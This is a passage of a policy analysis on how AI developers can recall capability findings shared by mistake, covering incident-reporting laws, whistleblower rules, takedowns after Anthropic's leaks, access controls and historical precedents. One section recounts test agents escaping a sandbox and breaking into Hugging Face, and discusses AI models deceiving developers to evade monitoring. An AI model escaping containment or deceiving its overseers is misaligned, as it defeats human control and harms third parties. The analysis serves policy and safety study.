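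The ban can also conflict with B's legal duties. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. If B tried A's method before the notice arrived and found the dangerous ability, it could hardly keep publishing reassuring results from its older tests. A clause that required B to ignore what it had found would force it to break either the contract or the law. A court would probably not enforce the clause to that extent.

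Alternatively, B could be allowed to use the method, but only to test its own models for the same ability and to build safeguards against it. Only named evaluators, chosen from people who had already read the annex, could take part. They would work on an isolated system, finish within a set period such as thirty days, and then delete the method and the scripts, though B could keep the result. The Frontier Model Forum's members already allow safety evaluations with information they share on purpose, so this permission would extend an existing rule to information shared by mistake.

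A has some good objections. The permission would give B something that A had decided not to give it, and the more dangerous the annex, the stronger B's case for using it. B could also use the elicitation method to improve a product, since a technique that gets more out of a model in a test may do the same for customers. B would promise not to do this, but A couldn't easily check. Someone could also copy the file during the extra thirty days of use.

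An outside evaluator could avoid some of these problems by taking the method from A, running the test on B's model and giving B only the result. No one else at B would learn the method, but the evaluation would take time to arrange and one more organisation would hold the method.

For an elicitation method, the narrow permission seems the better default. The twelve readers already know the method, and a total ban leaves the public exposed to an ability that B could have found in a week. A total ban is right for A's launch plan and for the harmful output that A's model produced, because B has no safety reason to keep the plan and can usually test its own model without the output. If the method is exceptionally dangerous, the agreement could let A insist on the outside evaluator.

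### Reports that the law requires

A recall clause could also help to hide a danger. A developer might send another developer evidence of a serious problem, regret it, and recall every copy before a government learns of the problem. The clause therefore needs exceptions, starting with one for legally required reports. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all require developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents.

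| Law | Which developers | Deadline for a report | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Those that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations | 15 days after discovery | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same computing threshold, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 1 January 2027 |
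| Illinois, SB 315 | Same computing threshold | 72 hours after having reason to believe that an incident occurred | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, and the developer must then tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Only "large" developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, face civil penalties for failing to report. The maximum in California is $1 million per violation. Illinois allows up to $3 million for a repeat violation, and New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote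 the RAISE Act, sets the same limit. Governor Hochul signed the original Act in December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The Illinois governor signed SB 315 on 6 July (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The Illinois law's requirements for published safety frameworks and audits start on 1 January 2028, a year later than the rest (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

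The states use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
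- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve particular conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Under the European definition, a single death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure counts as a "serious incident".

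None of these definitions covers a test result by itself. A's discovery that its model can write attack code is not an incident, and neither is the email that carried the annex to B. But all three state laws also require large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model, and to send the state a summary of any such assessment of models they use internally, normally every three months. If B's tests with A's method show a catastrophic risk, B may have to include the result in those summaries, and the recall clause has to allow that.

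Reporting an incident usually doesn't require the recipient to reveal the method. A California incident report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description and whether the model was being used internally. According to CalMatters (2025), the public can't obtain these reports through records requests, and even the copies sent to legislators and the governor may have trade secrets removed. In most cases, the recipient could therefore comply with both the law and the recall if it kept enough of a record to write the report.

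### Whether the Hugging Face breach was reportable

An incident in July 2026 showed how little the state definitions cover. OpenAI was testing the cyberattack skills of agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. It had switched off their safety classifiers and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people publish AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its agents were responsible.

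In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an Institute for Law and AI analysis, Arnold and Llerena (2026) compared these facts with the shared state definition. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below a billion dollars. That left only the deception category, which has three elements.

They thought the agents might have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, since they bypassed its restrictions. But the agents might just have used every available means to solve the task, and the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. The second element, that the behaviour occurred outside a test designed to elicit it, was arguably met, because OpenAI had designed a test of hacking in a closed environment and hadn't planned for an attack on a real company.

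The third element was the most difficult. A successful attack by autonomous agents shows greater capability, but so do most improvements in a model, and this attack caused limited financial harm. Arnold and Llerena considered that far removed from mass casualties and concluded that the breach was arguably not reportable. In any case, only California's law was in force at the time, so the shorter deadlines in New York's and Illinois's laws could not have applied.

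Arnold and Llerena criticise the definition for making a developer establish, before it reports anything, facts that a report is supposed to bring out. Officials can't tell whether agents deceived their developer until they have details of the test, the prompts and the logs. Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report on how much an event could change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. The duty would cover unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or cyberattacks, and security failures, even if nobody had been hurt. They also want more information about unreleased models that developers use internally.

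Their proposal would probably make some capability findings reportable as well. To limit the burden, they suggest periodic reports for less urgent matters, a minimal first notice while a developer is still handling an emergency, and anonymous or combined reports in some cases. They also ask for clear confidentiality rules. A recall agreement based only on today's definitions could soon be out of date, so its exception should cover any report the law requires at the time.

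### Should voluntary sharing trigger a report?

The Frontier Model Forum advises governments not to design sharing arrangements that inadvertently trigger reporting duties, because companies would then rationally share less. It also prefers narrow, precise definitions of a reportable incident, because very broad duties could overwhelm officials with reports and make serious cases harder to spot.

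This fear is reasonable. If A had to file a government report every time it warned B about a possible weakness, A's lawyers would review each warning, and A would never send some of them. Early findings are often wrong, and a developer that can discuss them informally may correct a mistake before officials act on it.

However, the Forum's argument doesn't justify an exemption for facts that are reportable anyway. Under the state laws, an incident triggers the duty to report, whether or not the developer has told anyone about it. A message from A to B might show when A learned the facts, and so could be evidence that A reported late, but A can avoid that problem by reporting on time. If sharing with other companies could replace a report, six competitors might know about a serious incident while the governments responsible for public safety did not.

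Arnold and Llerena also argue that almost entirely voluntary reporting is unfair, because companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent. A minimum reporting duty for all companies would reduce that penalty. It might also make sharing between companies easier, because a developer that has already told the government has less to fear from telling a rival.

The two positions are compatible if sharing neither creates a reporting duty nor removes one. A could then tell B about a weak early signal without filing a report, but would still have to report an incident that met the legal definition. The same principle applies to recall. B should be able to report an incident involving its own model without A's permission, even if it found the problem with A's method. The agreement could ask B to tell A about the report, unless the law forbids it or doing so would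 cause delay.

### Employees who speak up

A recall also must not prevent individuals from reporting dangers or violations. Under SB 53, a developer may not make or enforce a contract that prevents certain employees from disclosing a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's transparency rules. The developer also may not retaliate against them for such disclosures. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

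The protection applies to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. B's evaluators would normally qualify. The contractor who received the annex probably wouldn't, and neither would an office assistant who happened to see it, although California's general whistleblower law may help employees who don't qualify. It is also unclear how the rule applies when B's employee reports a danger from A's model, because the text refers to the developer's own activities. The simplest solution is for the agreement to expressly protect reports of danger, whoever makes them and whichever company's model they concern.

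Illinois has nearly the same rules and adds its emergency management agency to the list of recipients. According to BillTrack50, SB 315 also extends the state's general whistleblower law to good-faith disclosures of violations of the new Act. The final version of New York's law has no whistleblower protections of its own, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The EU's general whistleblower directive covers reports of breaches of the AI Act.

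A further exception applies throughout the United States under section 1833(b) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. Nobody is liable under federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, or for including a secret in a court filing made under seal. Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality contracts with employees, which the section defines to include contractors and consultants. An employer can't recover extra damages or legal fees under the federal act from an employee whose contract omits it.

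The federal immunity applies only to suspected violations of law, and a dangerous capability may not violate any. Its text also refers only to liability under trade secret law, so a company might still try to sue for breach of contract. If an evaluator at B believed that the annex revealed a catastrophic danger but no offence, SB 53 would offer better protection than section 1833(b). Neither law protects someone who sends the method to a newspaper or posts it online, and a recall clause can still forbid that.

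## What retraction can achieve once information has been copied

A recall clause can prohibit Developer B's employees from posting the annex online, but it doesn't bind strangers who find it there. Developer A could then close the source of the leak, ask websites to remove copies, or go to court. Anthropic did the first two in March 2026, after it exposed its own files twice within a week.

### The draft about Claude Mythos

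Anthropic kept the posts, images and documents for its website in a content management system that made files public by default. Anyone who knew how to query the system could fetch these files without logging in, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (2026). Anthropic's staff had apparently forgotten to restrict some of the files, which left close to 3,000 unpublished ones open to the public, including a draft post announcing a new model called Claude Mythos.

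Two security researchers found the material separately, and Fortune, the business magazine, told Anthropic about it on Thursday 26 March. Anthropic then stopped the public from searching the store and retrieving documents from it. Fortune published the story that night but did not report how long the store had been open or who else had read the draft.

In the draft, Anthropic called Mythos "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and warned of a coming wave of models that could exploit software flaws faster than defenders could respond. It also claimed dramatically higher scores on cybersecurity tests than Claude Opus 4.6, its best model until then. The leak therefore revealed that the capability existed and roughly how it compared with that of other models. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) mentions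 no elicitation method or harmful output. The draft also included commercial details that a competition lawyer would have kept from rivals, such as a new, more expensive tier of models and the plan for a gradual launch.

Closing the store kept new readers from the draft, but Fortune's reporters had already read it. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed that the company was testing a model that was "a step change" in performance. Anthropic had planned to give defenders early access so that they could strengthen their software first, and the leak revealed the danger to attackers before most defenders had the model. But the attackers didn't have the model either, and Anthropic later released it only to selected organisations. O'Brien and colleagues' reasoning implies that defenders still had time to prepare.

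Nolan also points out that AI coding tools make exposed files much easier to find, because they can write scripts that search whole stores and recognise patterns in file names. A developer that leaves a finding on an obscure server for an afternoon can no longer assume that nobody found it.

### The Claude Code source and how takedown works

The second mistake came on 31 March, when Anthropic released an update to Claude Code, its programming assistant, that included a source map. This is a debugging file that links the compressed code users run to the original code programmers wrote. The file pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage that held the full source code, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). The archive contained about 1,900 files and 512,000 lines. A security researcher, Chaofan Shou, quickly spotted the file, and within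 hours people had put copies of the source code on GitHub, the main website for sharing code.

The leak exposed only the software that connects the model to other tools and gives it instructions and guardrails. It included no model weights and was not a capability finding. It could still affect safety, because someone who knows how the guardrails work may find a way around them. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that Anthropic had made a similar mistake in February 2025.

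Anthropic withdrew the faulty update and turned to copyright law. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a copyright owner can send a website a notice that identifies infringing material. A website that removes the material promptly is not liable for its users' infringement, so it has good reason to comply. No judge checks the notice first. A user can object with a counter-notice, and the website must restore the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues. The procedure is much faster than a lawsuit, and the owner doesn't need a contract with anyone who copied the file.

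GitHub's design made this notice unusually powerful. A project on GitHub is called a repository, and another user's copy of it is called a fork. GitHub links forks to their parent, so disabling the parent automatically disables them all. Because many forks differ from the parent, GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* announced in 2014 that copyright owners would have to identify each infringing fork. There now appears to be an exception for large networks. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that GitHub disabled the entire network of more than 8,100 repositories because the network had over 100 members and Anthropic had claimed that most forks infringed as much as the parent.

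Many of the 8,100 repositories covered by the takedown contained no leaked code. The takedown also reached legitimate forks of Anthropic's public Claude Code repository. One developer lost a fork in which he had only proposed an edit to a published file. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) describes how Anthropic narrowed the request within hours to one repository and 96 forks, so GitHub could restore the rest. Boris Cherny, the engineer who created Claude Code, said the wider takedown was unintentional.

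Jenkins's title and heise online's *Claude Code Leak* refer to 8,100 notices or requests, but 8,100 is the number of repositories that GitHub disabled. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* repeats a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic had more than 8,000 copies and adaptations removed. That figure probably overstates the number of leaked copies, since the narrowed request covered only 97 repositories, about 1% of the original total.

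Taking down whole networks of repositories generally risks this kind of overreach. According to GitHub figures cited by Jenkins, 2,661 notices affected 47,288 repositories in 2025, about 18 per notice. A developer trying to contain a dangerous method might reasonably accept some mistaken removals for a few hours. But the people whose work is removed by mistake have done nothing wrong, and they may be less willing to help next time.

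### The rewritten version

The takedown removed direct copies, but not a new program based on them. Overnight, Korean developer Sigrid Jin used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to rewrite the core of Claude Code in another programming language, Python. The result, Claw-Code, soon had about 100,000 bookmarks on GitHub and was still online when Jenkins wrote at the end of April.

Nobody has tested in court whether Claw-Code is lawful. Programmers who want to imitate a product without infringing its copyright have traditionally used two teams. One studies the original and describes what it does, and the other, which has never seen the original, writes new code from the description. One person with an AI tool probably cannot keep those jobs separate. Jenkins thinks Claw-Code is probably a derivative work, which would normally need Anthropic's permission, though Jin might argue that it is fair use.

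Whatever a court decided about Claw-Code, copyright does not protect most of a capability finding, because it covers the wording of a document or program and not the facts, ideas or methods in it. If someone posted A's annex, A could ask the website to remove verbatim copies. But A could not use copyright to demand the removal of someone else's explanation of the method in their own words, or of a statement that the model has the capability.

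Copyright may not protect the harmful output, because American law requires a human author. Jenkins raises this problem for Claude Code, since Claude reportedly wrote about 90% of it. The problem is worse for attack code that a model wrote by itself during a test. A developer that knowingly claims a copyright it doesn't have can be liable for damages, so for such output it might have to rely on the website's own rules against harmful content.

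### The chance of removing every copy

The more copies there are, the less likely A is to remove them all. As a simple model, suppose there are n copies and A removes each one with probability r, independently of the others. The probability that A removes all of them is then rⁿ.

In the hypothetical case, thirteen copies of the annex exist outside A. If A has a 95% chance of removing each copy, its chance of removing all thirteen is 0.95¹³, or about 51%. For 96 copies, the number of forks in Anthropic's narrowed request, the chance is about 0.7%. The table shows how these figures change with r.

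| Chance of removing each copy | Chance of removing all 13 | Chance of removing all 96 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 25% | 0.004% |
| 95% | 51% | 0.7% |
| 99% | 88% | 38% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 91% |

To have a 95% chance of removing all 96 copies, A would have to remove each one with about 99.95% probability. Few procedures that depend on people searching their own files are that reliable. A prompt notice helps more than a thorough search later, because it keeps the number of copies small.

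### Why real copies are not independent

Copies under one person's control tend to be removed together. Twelve of the thirteen copies of the annex are on B's systems, and an administrator who finds one in the mail system can probably find the rest. If those twelve are either all removed or all left, with a 95% chance of removal, and the contractor's copy has an independent 95% chance, A's chance of removing everything is 0.95², or about 90%. The same thing happened on a larger scale at GitHub, where one decision disabled all the linked forks.

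Copies also differ in how hard they are to remove, which lowers A's chance of removing all of them for a given average. Suppose B is certain to delete its twelve copies but the contractor has only a 35% chance of deleting the last one. The average is still 95%, but the chance of removing everything is 35%, rather than the 51% it would be if each copy independently had a 95% chance of deletion. After a public leak, some people will want to keep the file and will hide their copies. The average is then almost useless to A, because a single copy that can't be removed reduces the chance of complete removal to zero.

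The model also assumes that A knows n and that n stays the same. B can check its logs and give A a number, but after a public leak, nobody can count the private downloads, and people may make new copies while the owner is removing the old ones. An owner that has removed every copy it knows of therefore can't tell whether others remain.

The model doesn't cover memory or paraphrase. Deleting files doesn't remove what readers remember or what they, like Jin, have rewritten in their own words. A method short enough to remember can therefore survive even if r is 100%. Deletion achieves more when the finding is a long piece of attack code or a large dataset, because these are harder to reproduce from memory.

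Removing every copy is difficult, but A doesn't always need to do so. A copy on a criminal forum could do far more harm than one on a forgotten backup drive, which may never do any. PiunikaWeb reported that the directly leaked Claude Code files had become harder to find after the takedown. Making a dangerous method harder to find would keep it from casual readers and perhaps some incompetent criminals, but probably not from an intelligence agency that had downloaded it in the first hour.

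### When a takedown attracts readers

People may also take an attempt to remove information as a sign that it is worth having. In 2003 the singer Barbra Streisand sued a photographer over an aerial picture of her house in California, one of thousands he had taken to document the coast. People had downloaded the picture six times before the lawsuit, and two of those downloads were by her lawyers. In the following month more than 420,000 people visited the website that hosted it. People now call this the Streisand effect.

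It is harder to say how much attention Anthropic's takedown attracted. The post that revealed the leak received more than 30 million views, according to Business Standard's *Claude Code leak* (2026), and Claude Code was already very popular, so the code would have spread widely even without a takedown notice. But the takedown clearly had some influence on the rewrite. A Wall Street Journal passage in Slashdot's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedown Requests To Remove 8,000+ Copies of Claude Code* (2026) describes a programmer who wanted to keep the information available without risking a takedown. Futurism's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users' Vulgar Language* reports that Jin told Business Insider the affair had become "a massive sharing party".

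A takedown request can itself point people to the file. GitHub publishes the takedown notices it receives, and each notice has to identify the material. This is a useful check on abuse of the takedown process when the material is an ordinary program. For a dangerous capability finding, however, a public notice would confirm that the file is genuine and that its owner considers it important, and anyone who already had an unexplained copy would learn what it was.

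Before seeking a takedown, a developer has to compare the readers the takedown would keep out with those it would attract. If only a few people have seen an obscure posting, a private request to the website's security staff that names the file without explaining its contents is probably best. If thousands of people have already discussed the material, a takedown will attract few new readers, but it will also keep few out.

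There are still reasons to act after information has been copied. An owner that does nothing may weaken a later trade secret claim. Removing working attack code from a popular website also makes it less convenient to use, which matters if many potential users have little skill. Silence is easier to justify when the leak is only a fact that people can repeat in one sentence, since a takedown can't suppress it.

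### Rediscovery by other developers

Even if A removed every copy of its annex and every reader forgot it, another developer could still find the same capability by training and testing a comparable model. Rediscovery therefore limits how long even perfect secrecy can be useful.

Open-weight models offer a rough guide to that limit. After a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them, run the model and remove its safeguards, and nobody can withdraw it. Once an open-weight model has a dangerous ability, an attacker no longer needs A's model or a way around its filters.

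Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on tests of cyber skills as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

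These estimates suggest that secrecy about a new cyber capability may lose much of its value within about half a year of the model's release. But they are averages of test performance, not forecasts for a particular finding, and should be used cautiously for several reasons.

Both estimates count from a model's release, but developers often discover a capability before then. If A finds the ability three months before launch and an open-weight model matches it four months after launch, the gap is seven months. The open-weight lag is also a poor guide to when a closed rival will catch up. B might find the ability in its own model next week, though that alone would not make it available to the public.

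How far open-weight models lag depends on what researchers measure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and GLM-5.2 was new in June, which implies a lag of about six months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a measured gap of four months could be closer to eight.

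The trend is also uncertain. AISI found a narrower gap on cyber tasks than in 2025, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the general gap had widened slightly since October. Neither estimate concerns biological weapons, for which an attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill.

Some of the apparent rediscovery may be copying. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of two leading American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Its developer, Z.ai, did not respond to Axios. If the suggestion is right, the lag partly measures how quickly a rival can learn from a model's answers after release. Outsiders can't learn this way from a model its developer hasn't released, so secrecy about such a model might last longer than the estimates imply.

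A model can have an ability that nobody has noticed. If A's engineers needed months to find the right elicitation method, users of an equally capable open-weight model might need months as well. Keeping the method secret can therefore still be useful after the underlying ability has become common, at least until someone publishes a similar method.

### How much delay defenders need

Delay is enough by itself if defenders are ready before attackers gain the capability, whether through a leak or rediscovery. Otherwise, attackers have an advantage until defenders are ready.

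Suppose developer A's model finds a serious flaw in a widely used program, and in four months attackers will have a model that can find it too. The program's maker needs three months to write and distribute a repair. If A tells the maker immediately and the flaw otherwise stays secret, the repair arrives a month before attackers have their model. If A waits two months to tell the maker, the repair arrives a month too late.

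Four months is far too short for other defences. An electricity company may need years to replace old control equipment. If it needs two, keeping the finding secret for four months reduces its exposure from twenty-four months to twenty, but the company also needs temporary protection, such as disconnecting the equipment from the internet. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, AISI warns that the narrowing gap leaves cyber defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

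A recall has limited value for the same reason. If A notices its mistake three months after the finding, and an open-weight model will have the ability four to seven months after it, then even a perfect recall can gain at most one to four months. That time may be very valuable if a repair is nearly ready, but if defenders can't use it, A might do better to focus on warning them.

When attackers already know the method, telling defenders quickly is usually better than trying to make it secret again. But there is little to gain by letting a harmful output spread if no defender needs it.

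### United States v. The Progressive

In 1979 the American government sought a court order to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, from publishing an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, the freelance journalist who wrote it, had worked out the design from published material, interviews with scientists and visits to weapons factories, without access to classified documents.

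The government learned of the article before publication and sued to stop it. It relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out. Lawyers call such information "born secret". On 9 March, Judge Robert Warren ordered the magazine not to publish the disputed material, and on 26 March he issued a preliminary injunction.

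Warren accepted that the article was no do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb requires enormous resources, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster. He reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously limit free speech, while wrongly ruling against the government could contribute to a nuclear war, which would end everyone's right to speak. The magazine's supporters replied that the information was already available to any capable physicist, so the order would censor Americans without stopping a foreign government.

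Their argument gained support in May, when a researcher working for the magazine's side found a government report with sensitive weapon design details on the open shelves of a public library at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Officials had declassified it by mistake. The government tried to restrict the report again and argued that an accidental release did not put the information in the public domain, but it could hardly know who had already read it.

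Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote to a senator to complain about the government's handling of the case. He included his own account of the bomb's design and sent copies to newspapers. One in Madison, Wisconsin, printed the letter on 16 September, and the government abandoned its lawsuit the next day. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

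The order bound the magazine for about six months, so suppression had some effect. But it applied only to a few named people, and anyone else who worked out the information or found the misplaced report could make it public. The case also made a technical article in a small magazine famous. The delay might have been valuable if defenders had needed only a few months to complete a protective measure, but none was pending.

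An AI developer would have less legal help than the government had in 1979, because no comparable American law makes a capability finding secret from the moment it is made. A court could still enforce a contract or protect a trade secret, subject to the limits on restraining publishers.

Someone who read Morland's article still needed a fission bomb to set off the hydrogen bomb, as well as special materials and a large weapons industry. In that respect the article was more like an elicitation method, which is of little use without the model, than like working attack code.

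## Restricted access to findings and models

Restricted access lets only approved people see a finding or use a model, on stated conditions. It starts earlier than takedowns, recalls and lawsuits. By the time the government sued *The Progressive*, for example, Howard Morland had already worked out the bomb's design and written it down. If fewer people hold the dangerous parts of a finding, there are fewer chances for those parts to get out. Biologists have argued about such arrangements since 2011, and Anthropic has run one for an AI model since April 2026.

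### How access limits reduce the chance of an accident

Suppose each person with access to a file has a probability p of accidentally releasing it in a year, independently of the others. If n people have access for t years, the chance of at least one release is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿᵗ. The table uses p = 1%, a figure invented only to show the pattern.

| People with access | Length of access | Chance of at least one accidental release |
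|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 years | 55% |
| 12 | 2 years | 21% |
| 12 | 3 months | 3% |
| 3 | 3 months | 0.75% |

In this model, giving access for an eighth of the time reduces the risk as much as giving it to an eighth of the people. In practice, readers differ, and one careless person may account for most of the risk. Developer A's staff also count towards n, since the person who attached the annex worked for A.

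### The parts of an access scheme

Most working examples of restricted access come from medical research, where repositories hold patient data that they can't publish. According to ImmPort, an American repository of immunology studies, researchers must usually verify their identity, get approval for their intended use and accept a data use agreement before downloading a controlled dataset. A could ask the same of B's evaluators. Vetting would give A a list of approved people, and A can set its mail system to block findings sent to anyone else. That would stop most misdirected emails, even though vetting doesn't make anyone more careful.

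The next choice is how finely to divide the material. *Tiered Access to Research Data for Secondary Analysis* (Marcotte, Rush and Ogden-Schuette, 2023) argues that a simple split between public and restricted data is no longer enough, and describes seven tiers, each with more requirements than the last. The four layers of a capability finding, from the bare fact to the harmful output, are natural tiers. But they reduce accidents only if A stores them separately. An employee who writes reports for other companies needs the results but not the method. If that employee hadn't been able to open the folder containing the annex, they couldn't have attached it.

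A can also let people read a document without giving them a copy. Virginia Tech's *Accessing NIH Controlled-Access Datasets* requires researchers to work with data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) inside approved secure computing environments, which they can reach only from devices that the university manages. If A had put its report in a similar environment, the twelve people at B could still have read the annex, but A could have ended everyone's access by changing one setting. Someone could still photograph the screen, though this is unlikely to happen by accident.

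Viewing is less practical when the recipient has to use the material. To test its own model with A's method, B would have to bring the model into A's environment or take the method out of it, and B is unlikely to give a competitor access to an unreleased model. A third party could host both, but that would add another organisation that might make a mistake.

A developer that shares a restricted annex can mark each copy so that leaks can be traced. It can print the recipient's name across the pages, or make small changes in spacing or wording that differ from copy to copy. If the annex appears on a public website, the developer can tell whose copy it was and ask that person who else received it. Two recipients who compared their copies could find and remove the hidden differences, and a paraphrase wouldn't preserve them. These weaknesses matter less for accidental leaks, because honest recipients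 have no reason to remove a mark.

Logs of who opened a file serve a similar purpose for material that stays on A's system, and they let A send a recall notice within an hour to the people who opened it. But the logs are sensitive, because they list everyone who knows the method.

Finally, access should end. At dbGaP, an NIH database of genetic studies, a committee handles access renewals and annual progress reports from projects that use the data. Stony Brook University's *NIH Controlled-Access Data* also tells researchers to reconsider the requirements when people join or leave a project, when its purpose changes, or when the data moves to a different computing environment. AI researchers often change employers, so A should tie access to a person's current job as well as to a date. Expiry prevents further access to the file but, like a recall, doesn't affect what the reader remembers.

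### The Traffic Light Protocol

The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) is a standard way for cybersecurity teams to tell recipients how far they may pass information on. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association of cyberattack responders, published the current version in August 2022. That version has four labels, one of which has a stricter form.

| Label | FIRST's definition | What it would let B do with A's report |
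|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | "For the eyes and ears of individual recipients only, no further disclosure" | The people A chose may show it to nobody else, even at B |
| TLP:AMBER | "Limited disclosure": recipients may pass it on only "on a need-to-know basis within their organization and its clients" | They may show it to colleagues and clients who need it to protect themselves or prevent further harm |
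| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | A form of AMBER that "restricts sharing to the organization only" | They may show it to colleagues who need it, but to nobody outside B |
| TLP:GREEN | "Limited disclosure, recipients can spread this within their community" | They may show it to peers in the community, but not post it publicly |
| TLP:CLEAR | "Recipients can spread this to the world, there is no limit on disclosure" | They may publish it |

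A sender can add further restrictions, and a recipient who wants to share more widely needs the sender's explicit permission.

These labels are only conventions. CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022), from the American government's cybersecurity agency, states that TLP "is not legally binding" and doesn't override legal obligations. FIRST adds that it did not design the labels to cover licensing terms or rules on handling and encryption. A label alone therefore doesn't give A a right to sue B or require B to delete anything. A and B could change that with a contract in which B promises to obey the labels.

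Under either form of AMBER, the employee who forwarded the annex to the contractor would have broken the protocol's rules. The Frontier Model Forum's published rules don't settle whether forwarding it was allowed. FIRST defines clients as those who receive cybersecurity services from an organisation. A contractor who tests models for B provides a service to B, so it isn't B's client. CISA likewise says that an organisation may not pass AMBER information to the companies that provide its cybersecurity without the sender's permission.

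Some of the Traffic Light Protocol's defaults are too loose for dangerous findings. If the sender of GREEN information doesn't define the community that may receive it, the default is everyone who works in cyber defence. A developer that labelled a biology finding GREEN could release it to thousands of people with no use for it. If a speaker at a meeting gives no label, CISA tells listeners to assume CLEAR. Developers that adopt the labels should probably treat an unlabelled finding as RED until the sender says otherwise.

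CISA also allows someone who holds AMBER+STRICT information to use it to protect outside organisations without showing them the document. For example, a security company could block a new kind of attack for all its customers without telling them how it works.

### The H5N1 papers

Restricting access to a finding requires a system built before the finding arrives, and in 2011 nobody had built one. Two groups of scientists had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 rarely passes from person to person, but by February 2013 it had killed 364 of the 615 people with confirmed infections, according to *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a report for Congress (Gottron and Shea, 2013). Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted his results to *Nature*, and Ron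 Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted his to *Science*. NIH had funded both projects but didn't realise how the results could be misused until it saw the manuscripts.

The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, for advice. The board thought the finding that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals was important, but feared that others could use the details to make such a virus. In late 2011 it recommended that the journals publish the conclusions and leave out the methods. It also wanted the government to give the full details to scientists and health officials who needed them. The Department of Health and Human Services agreed, and a statement reproduced by the National Academies said that the government was working on secure access. The advice was not binding, but Butler's *Research on Highly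 Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reported that both journals accepted it in principle, on the condition that the government built the system.

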